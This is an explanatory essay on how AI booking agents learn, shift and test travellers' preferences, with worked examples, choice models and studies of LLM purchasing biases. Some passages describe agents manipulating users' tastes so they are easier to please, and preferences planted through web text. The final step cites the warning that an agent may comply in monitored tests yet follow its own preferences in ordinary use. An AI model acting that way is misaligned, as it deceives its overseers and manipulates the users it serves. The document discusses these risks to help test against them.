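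A booking agent would influence a traveller's tastes mainly through what the traveller experiences. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference was already weak. The effect is less clear when an agent does the choosing. In the hurricane study, having to buy another brand of water once had no clear lasting effect, while the study of people who moved between states suggests that attachments build up over decades. One booking on train B probably changes almost nothing, but several hundred might change what the traveller prefers, and an agent could make that many before anyone checked.

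### Whose preferences should count

If an agent can change a person's tastes, "do what the person wants" is an incomplete instruction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives for an AI system. The objectives differ in which version of the person judges the outcome.

Suppose an agent could start booking first class for a traveller who resents the expense. The traveller considers each of the first three first-class trips €30 worse than second class. From the fourth trip on, they are used to the comfort and consider each one €10 better. If the agent adds up these judgements as the traveller makes them, 20 trips in first class are worth 17 × 10 − 3 × 30 = €80 more than 20 in second, so it will upgrade the traveller against their wishes. If it plans only ten trips ahead, upgrading loses €20, so it will keep booking second class.

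If the agent instead always goes by the traveller's original judgement, it never upgrades them. But if it learned their tastes after they had become used to first class, it would keep booking first class and, if it could, talk them out of any later wish to economise.

| Objective | Who judges each outcome | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that moment | The agent changes people so that they are easier to please |
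| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up satisfied |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
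| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| Privileged | One version that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. The usual method of training language models on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a response after it has affected them. An agent that follows a fixed estimate of someone's preferences from an old record of their choices resembles initial reward. Periodically refitting the model may not help someone whose preference is already entrenched, because they may express the same preference again.

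Even optimizing for initial reward can lead an AI to change someone. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes and keeps encouraging him to stay in it.

The paper proposes ParetoUD, which allows an AI to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without the AI, judged by that version's own preferences. Among the policies that pass this test, it excludes any policy if another would make one version better off and none worse off. The first-class upgrade fails the test because the original traveller objects. Many good changes also fail, since a person who has not yet made them may object just as strongly. The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either permits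 undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

A booking agent that uses a choice model to pick the best train for today has little reason to change the traveller's tastes, because it gains nothing from later trips. It would have an incentive to change them if a developer trained it to maximise satisfaction or spending over many months. The loop described at the start of this section can arise without that incentive if records are kept carelessly.

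Tomašev and colleagues mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person's choices should give some weight to their past, present and expected future values. An agent that learns only from past choices gives no weight to future values. When it buys a single train ticket, it should follow the traveller's present wishes. Expected future values should count for much more when a choice is hard to undo, as with a ten-year contract or a move to another city.

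### What studies of narrowing have found

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents narrow people's choices. In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Two agents based on a language model then picked the same number for each person. The generic agent was given no information about the person, while the personalised agent was given a 20-line summary drawn from the person's ChatGPT history.

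The generic agent's picks were much more mainstream than people's own. The personalised agent's were 0.74 standard deviations less mainstream, which is the opposite of what the paper's subtitle suggests. But they were also 0.18 standard deviations less varied than people's own picks on one of two measures of variety. On the other measure, they were spread as evenly over genres as people's own.

The agents' picks became even more mainstream and less varied when they chose one item at a time, and when the personalised agent worked from past choices in the same domain. A booking agent does both. But agents that used same-domain choices were better at giving adventurous people more adventurous selections.

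The first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans had followed. Agents chose between pairs of pages that the same person had followed, and both agents' selections were less distinctive and covered fewer topics than random picks from the same pairs. Random picks are a demanding baseline, because any consistent rule is likely to produce less variety than random selection. Both studies show that an agent can choose more narrowly than its user. Neither followed people over time, so they don't show whether the user's tastes then narrow.

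Simulations of recommendation systems have produced differing results. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase data and found that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more diverse, while purchases as a whole concentrated on a few popular items. A person could therefore see more variety from their agent even as everyone's agents converged on the same products.

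*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a feedback loop between a chatbot and all its users. The chatbot learns people's beliefs and repeats them, and people take its answers as independent confirmation, so they count their own opinions twice. In the paper's model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. The AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁ relative to its own, and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1.

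For one person and one agent, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one of them must give the other's view more weight than its own. Personal agents are safer in this respect than a chatbot shared by millions of people. The model is also about facts, which have a true value, unlike taste.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the effect in 837,989 ChatGPT conversations collected over a year, measuring the variety of ideas in users' messages. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, variety fell over time among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. Variety turned downward at each of three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When they checked the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They don't know why the drops occurred and call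 the evidence early-stage. The evidence justifies monitoring personal agents, but it doesn't establish that they lock anyone in.

### When old preferences deserve protection

An agent that gave up old preferences easily would also have faults. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the agent absorbs 41% of a lasting change within five steps at an update rate of 0.1, and 97% at a rate of 0.5. The faster rate reduces the person's lag from 40 to 24, but a seller could then replace almost the entire estimate with a promotion lasting five trips. Tomašev and colleagues add that rapid updating may make the agent swing back and forth.

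People also make commitments that they intend to keep even when their moods change. In one example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. No amount of data about Alice can determine which request the assistant should follow. It helps if she says at the start how she can lift the rule, as with the traveller who forbids Friday upgrades.

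*Constructive Alignment* separates passing wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and basic values, and an agent's model should not update all of these at the same speed. If a traveller has refused to fly for five years because of the climate, one emergency flight shouldn't erase that commitment from the model, and the agent shouldn't keep suggesting flights for the sake of variety.

The agent can decide how quickly to respond to evidence based partly on its source. A direct statement from the traveller should take effect at once, their own bookings should change the estimate gradually, and text from web pages shouldn't change it at all. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an assistant with similar rules. Current requests override stored preferences, and stated preferences override inferred ones. An optional learning process adds an inferred preference only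 after consistent evidence from several sessions.

### Keeping the agent's own choices out of the evidence

Each entry in the record is already labeled with who made the choice, so the easiest safeguard is to leave the agent's own bookings out of the estimate. In the opening example, the weight on €24 then stays at 0.80 after ten trips.

The traveller's reactions to those bookings provide some evidence of their preferences. Suppose the agent books B, and the traveller switches to A on half of the trips where they prefer A. They keep B with a probability of 0.77 if they value an hour at €24 and 0.70 if they value it at €12. Keeping B is then about a third as informative as choosing it themselves. If they correct only one unwanted booking in ten, keeping B is about a twentieth as informative.

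A switch to A, by contrast, is as informative as an ordinary booking of A. But an agent that learned from the switches and ignored the bookings the traveller kept would underestimate the value of their time. It needs to count both, each with the right probability. It can use other travellers' records to estimate how often people correct unwanted bookings.

Labelling improves accuracy but doesn't guarantee variety. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) tests a method that corrects a recommender for its own influence on the data. Where the feedback loop had made users' experiences more similar, the correction reduced that similarity, but in another setting it increased similarity.

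### Offering something different

To get fresh evidence, the agent can occasionally send the traveller the full list of trains and ask them to choose, without showing which one it would have booked. Doing this on every tenth trip takes someone who travels 40 times a year about four minutes a year. Because this yields only four choices, the agent should ask when the list is likely to reveal the most about the traveller's preferences. If the traveller picks the slow train four times when the fast one saves two hours for €36, the weight on €24 falls from 0.80 to 0.27. Choosing A over B four times would lower it only to 0.56.

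A list may not be enough for someone who has never worked on a slow train and doesn't know they would like it. The agent can suggest a trial: "Train A is €20 cheaper on Thursday and you have no calls. Do you want to try it?" It shouldn't secretly book A as an experiment, because the traveller would be paying for it. Matz and colleagues suggest letting users set how much exploration they want.

Someone also has to decide which alternatives the agent shows. If sellers can pay to be included, the alternatives become advertising. A simple public rule, such as showing the cheapest suitable train that the traveller hasn't taken this year, makes it harder for sellers to buy a place.

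### Expiry, review and correction

Subscriptions provide good evidence for expiry dates. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card data to study what happens when a card is replaced and subscribers have to renew actively. They found that cancellations were much more common in those months, and they estimate that failure to cancel roughly doubles sellers' revenues on average. Some who cancelled may only have wanted to avoid entering a new card number, but many had evidently been paying for things they no longer valued.

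How long a stored preference lasts should depend on its kind. Once a preference expires, the agent should not settle a choice on it alone until the traveller confirms it. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) proposes a memory system in which users set how long the agent keeps each type of information. A preference for one station during a three-month project could expire with the project, while a need for step-free access should stay until the traveller removes it.

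A periodic review can catch both stale estimates and planted preferences if it shows where each came from. A user can easily reject "You prefer company X (from a web page, 4 May)" but might approve the same line without its source. The review should be short, since people tend to approve long lists without reading them. It is less useful for people whose tastes the agent has held in place, because they will sincerely confirm the agent's existing estimates, so they need the trial on the slow train.

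Gârbacea recommends that users be able to view, correct, delete and override whatever a system has learned about them. This works only if users know there is something to correct. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of its stored memories about users without a detectable command to do so. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 95%, of 7,051 memory updates. An agent should therefore tell the traveller when it stores a new preference that could change what it buys.

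Corrections also have to last. If the traveller changes the value of an hour from €24 to €12, the agent shouldn't restore €24 the next time it refits the model to old bookings. The Qwen assistant prevents delayed background updates from overwriting newer corrections, and it can't automatically add back a preference that the user has rejected. A booking agent should do the same. If the traveller's later choices seem to contradict the correction, the agent can show them those choices and ask whether the correction still applies.

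## Testing whether the agent's choices match the person's

Suppose the agent booked train A (€40, 150 minutes), but the traveller would have picked train B (€60, 90 minutes). The agent may have underestimated how much the traveller would pay to save an hour. Or its estimate may have been right and pointed to B, but the language model that made the booking took A because it was listed first. More data about the traveller can correct only the first error, so a developer needs to test the model of the traveller separately from the agent's use of it.

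### Predicting later choices

A model fitted to 40 bookings will usually match those 40 better than the next 10, so the test has to use bookings left out of the fitting, and these should be the most recent ones. If the developer left out 10 at random, the model could use a booking from June to predict one from May, and the test could hide a change in the traveller's tastes. With a short record, the developer can fit the model to the first 30 bookings, predict the 31st, refit with the actual 31st booking included, predict the 32nd, and so on.

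The test should include only choices the traveller made themselves, before seeing the agent's prediction. In their lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang also didn't tell subjects that the second round of choices would be used to score the agents, so subjects had no reason to make those choices match what they had written earlier.

The simplest score is the match rate, the share of these choices in which the traveller picked the model's most probable option. The developer should compare it with the match rates of rules that need no model, such as "repeat the last choice" and "buy the cheapest".

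On familiar lists, a choice model may predict no better than a simple rule. Suppose the traveller has the habit described earlier, which gives the train they took last time a €10 advantage. When the list contains only trains A and B, the rule "repeat the last choice" matches 63% of their bookings. A perfectly fitted choice model also matches 63%, because it always predicts the train they took last time. The model is more useful on lists that contain neither train, so the test should include some of those.

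One traveller's record is rarely enough to show which method is better. Suppose the model and a simple rule make different predictions on 20 trips, each a choice between two trains, and the model is right on 14. If the two methods were equally good, the model would still be right on 14 or more of those trips about 6% of the time.

### Why a high match rate can mean little

Suppose that on 80 of 100 trips, one train is both faster and cheaper, and the traveller takes it 97% of the time. The other 20 trips are close decisions. An agent that knows nothing about this traveller can pick the faster, cheaper train on the 80 trips and guess on the rest, for a match rate of 88%. A model that has learned enough about the traveller to get 65% of the close decisions right reaches 91%, only three points higher.

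The developer should therefore report the match rate for close decisions separately. To avoid selecting these decisions in the model's favour, the developer can define them in advance using other travellers' choices, for example as trips on which no train would attract more than 60% of travellers. A low match rate on these trips doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since even a perfect model can't predict the unrecorded reasons behind a close decision.

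An agent can also predict a person's choice correctly for the wrong reason. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, describes two customers whose agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is close to a meeting. The bookings are identical, so they don't show whether the customers would benefit more from soundproofing or from better transport links.

Gupta studied this problem with simulated users who had four kinds of preferences. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, chose for these users, and Gupta tried to infer from the logged choices which of two product improvements the users would value more. The answer remained uncertain in all 36 comparisons, and also when a control program always made the best choice for each user. In a follow-up with nine comparisons, the answer was clear in seven when a program read each user's main priority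 directly from their profile. Gupta's statistical method was deliberately cautious, so more data might have settled some of the original comparisons too.

A trip is a useful test when different explanations of the traveller's past choices predict different decisions, such as when the options are a fast train with a change and a slow direct one.

### Checking the probabilities

The match rate doesn't account for the probabilities the model assigned, which the agent needs when deciding whether to ask the person. If a model is calibrated, people choose about 70% of the options to which it assigns a probability of 0.7. The developer can check this by grouping the predictions by probability and comparing each group's average probability with how often people chose those options.

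Suppose the traveller takes the favoured train on 70% of trips. One model gives that train a probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.90. Both have a match rate of 70%. Log-loss, which penalizes misplaced confidence, is 0.61 for the first model and 0.76 for the second. The second model does worse than one that gives each train a probability of 0.5, which has a log-loss of 0.69. Dividing all of the second model's utilities by 2.6 would lower its probability from 0.90 to 0.70 without changing how it ranks the trains.

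Ten trips are too few to detect overconfidence reliably. A model that is correctly 90% confident in each forecast will still get seven or fewer of ten right about 7% of the time. If it claimed 90% confidence but got only 35 of 50 right, there would be little doubt that it was overconfident. A developer can get enough trips by pooling data from several travellers, but the pooled results may hide that the model is too sure about some people and not sure enough about others.

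Calibration isn't enough, because a model that gave B a probability of 0.55 on every trip would be calibrated for a traveller who takes B 55% of the time, even if it didn't use the fares. Neither calibration nor the match rate measures whether the traveller would endorse their choices. Judging that requires the other evidence described earlier.

### When the agent has preferences of its own

An agent with a perfect description of someone's tastes can still choose badly for them. In Gupta's experiment, the prompts stated each simulated user's preferences as numerical weights, so the models didn't have to infer them. GPT-5.4 Mini still picked the best of four options only 73% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Nano 56%. A language model's own biases can affect which train it books. If ordinary code picks the train instead, as recommended earlier, the developer can find such failures in the log.

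Suppose the language model treats first place on the list as worth €6. Train B is worth only €4 more to the traveller, so the agent books whichever train comes first. If the site lists them in random order, the agent books each train half the time and appears indifferent between them.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured such effects in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and badges, then fitted a logit model to each language model's choices. All three language models favoured the top row. Moving a product there from the bottom row offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% price increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%.

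Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The effects also persisted when the models received the products as a text list instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one. A developer therefore can't assume that earlier test results still apply after a model is updated.

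Some newer models still have these problems. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, showing each set of options in two orders. Five small models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. More capable models chose more consistently, and *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier research. But capable models didn't agree on what to buy. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 picked hotels that cost $247 a night on average, while Phi-4 Mini, a smaller model, picked hotels that cost $393. The prompt stated no preferences, so these differences show how each model chooses when a user's instructions are incomplete.

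Describing the user in words can make a model overcorrect. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 models and 30 people chose between the same pairs of products. A higher rating made 14 of the models 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product. For people the increase was 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero in that sample. When the prompt stated a single priority, such as a tight budget, the models largely ignored everything else. An agent told that the traveller "values speed" might therefore buy the fastest train at almost any fare, whereas a coefficient specifies how much the speed is worth.

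A developer can measure such biases in money. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered models two equivalent products, added a line of sales text to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of text seemed equally powerful, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increases that cancelled their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Some of the text, such as a claim about sales figures, may carry real information about quality, so its influence may not be entirely a mistake.

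The same method can measure a preference for one railway company or booking site. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents favoured some providers' tools over others that did the same job.

### Measuring how far the agent follows the person

These tests require the developer to guess what the agent might favour. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to infer the agent's own preferences from its choices. In the Luce Alignment Model, the agent uses the person's logit rule with probability α and its own rule the rest of the time:

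P(i) = α × u(i) / Σ u(j) + (1 − α) × v(i) / Σ v(j)

Here u(i) and v(i) are the weights that the person and the agent give option i. Each weight is the exponential of the option's utility to the person or the agent. Suleymanov calls α "compliance" and the similarity between u and v "alignment".

Suppose the person assigns weights of 6, 3 and 1 to options x, y and z, the agent assigns them weights of 1, 3 and 6, and compliance is 80%. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

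| Options offered | Rule | x | y | z | Odds of x over y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | Person's | 0.667 | 0.333 | – | 2.00 |
| x and y | Agent's own | 0.250 | 0.750 | – | 0.33 |
| x and y | Mixture | 0.583 | 0.417 | – | 1.40 |
| x, y and z | Person's | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| x, y and z | Agent's own | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| x, y and z | Mixture | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.67 |

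The mixture violates IIA even though both rules satisfy it. When the agent follows its own rule and z is available, it usually picks z. The person's rule therefore produces 90% of the remaining choices of x or y, up from 80% without z, which brings the odds between x and y closer to the person's.

If the developer also observes the person's choices, the shift in odds reveals compliance. Let a be the agent's observed probabilities and h the person's, with a subscript for the number of options offered:

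α = [a₃(x)a₂(y) − a₃(y)a₂(x)] / [a₃(x)h₂(y) + h₃(x)a₂(y) − a₂(x)h₃(y) − h₂(x)a₃(y)]

The numerator would be zero if the agent's odds stayed the same. Here it is 0.0333 and the denominator is 0.0417, which gives 0.80. The formula works because each rule satisfies IIA, so the terms that involve only one of the two rules cancel. This leaves α(1 − α)K in the numerator and (1 − α)K in the denominator, where K depends on how the two rules differ.

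The developer can then subtract the person's part from the agent's choice probabilities. For x, this gives (0.50 − 0.80 × 0.60)/0.20 = 0.10, the probability of choosing x under the agent's own rule.

Separating compliance from alignment matters when an agent changes. At 100% compliance, the agent in the example would choose exactly as the person does. If an update lowered its compliance to 80%, it would pick z, the person's least favourite option, 20% of the time instead of 10%. An agent that shared the person's preferences would choose the same way at any level of compliance.

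From the agent's choices alone, the developer can't tell which preferences are the person's and which are the agent's. A person with weights of 1, 3 and 6 and an agent that follows them 20% of the time would produce the same mixture. Suleymanov proves that with at least four options, the developer can almost always recover the two sets of weights and how often each applies from the agent's choices, but never which set belongs to the person. The developer could identify the person's set by assuming that the agent follows it more than half the time, but how often the agent follows it is what the developer wanted to measure.

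### What a shift in the odds leaves open

People's choices violate IIA too, as in the earlier example of a traveller who is in a hurry on only some trips. If that traveller used the weights 6, 3 and 1 on 80% of trips and 1, 3 and 6 on the rest, an agent that copied them perfectly would produce the same shift in odds from 1.40 to 1.67. The formula would put the agent's compliance at 0.5, because it is valid only if the person satisfies IIA. The developer should therefore check whether the person's own odds shift. Suleymanov notes that in a laboratory the developer can generate the person's choices from a logit rule, which avoids the problem.

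An agent can also depart from someone's preferences without any shift in the odds. Suppose it takes the traveller's tastes into account on every trip but always adds a bonus for company X. Its choices then follow their own logit rule, and its compliance under the Luce Alignment Model would be zero. Allouah and colleagues' regressions, which add a term for each bias to the product's utility, describe such an agent better.

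The Luce Alignment Model also treats the person's choice frequencies as the target, so an agent that always books the train with the highest utility for the traveller wouldn't count as compliant. Such an agent may still serve the traveller better than one that copies their inconsistent choices. To test it, the developer can count how often it books a train other than the one with the highest utility.

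Detecting the shift from 1.40 to 1.67 reliably takes more than 2,000 runs of each list, which is easy with software but impossible with one traveller. About 200 choices each from the agent and the person would usually be enough to notice that the agent picks z twice as often. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove that any general test of IIA with a low worst-case error needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of options. Lists of three or four trains are therefore the practical choice.

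The agent may also misread the list. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an agent that picks its favourite from the options it thinks it has, and show that its choices can all match the person's even if its preferences don't. For example, suppose the traveller prefers B to A and A to the slow train C, and the agent always mistakes C for A. The agent could rank C first and still pick the traveller's favourite from every list of two or three trains. If an update corrected the misreading, the agent might start buying C.

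A list containing only C would expose the mistake, because the agent would recommend A, which isn't on the list. Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer can work out the agent's full ranking if the agent never confuses two different lists. Their model assumes that the agent always makes the same choice from the same list, but language models often don't.

### A test plan for the booking agent

1. On every tenth trip, when the traveller chooses from the full list, store the agent's probabilities before showing them the trains. Select some of these trips at random, since lists chosen to reveal the most about the traveller will be harder to predict than usual. With 40 trips a year each, 500 travellers would provide 2,000 test choices.

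2. Compare the model's match rate and log-loss with those of a model fitted to all travellers, and its match rate with "repeat the last choice" and "buy the cheapest". Report close decisions separately. If the model does no better on those, the agent should ask more often.

3. Check calibration and rescale the utilities if necessary, then test the correction on the next batch of choices.

4. Create simulated travellers with known coefficients, such as −0.05 per euro and −0.02 per minute, and show the agent each list in several orders. Record how often it buys a train other than the best one, and how much value the traveller loses.

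5. Offer pairs of identical trains that differ only in position, company or badge, and raise the favoured train's fare until the agent picks it half the time. A bias worth more than €4 is enough to change the choice between A and B.

6. Have the agent copy out each list before choosing, and use ordinary code to compare the copy with the original. Include lists with only one train.

7. Repeat the tests with simulated travellers whenever the language model or its prompt changes. Compare the results with the log of real bookings as well, because, as Suleymanov warns, an agent may comply in a monitored test and follow its own preferences in ordinary use.
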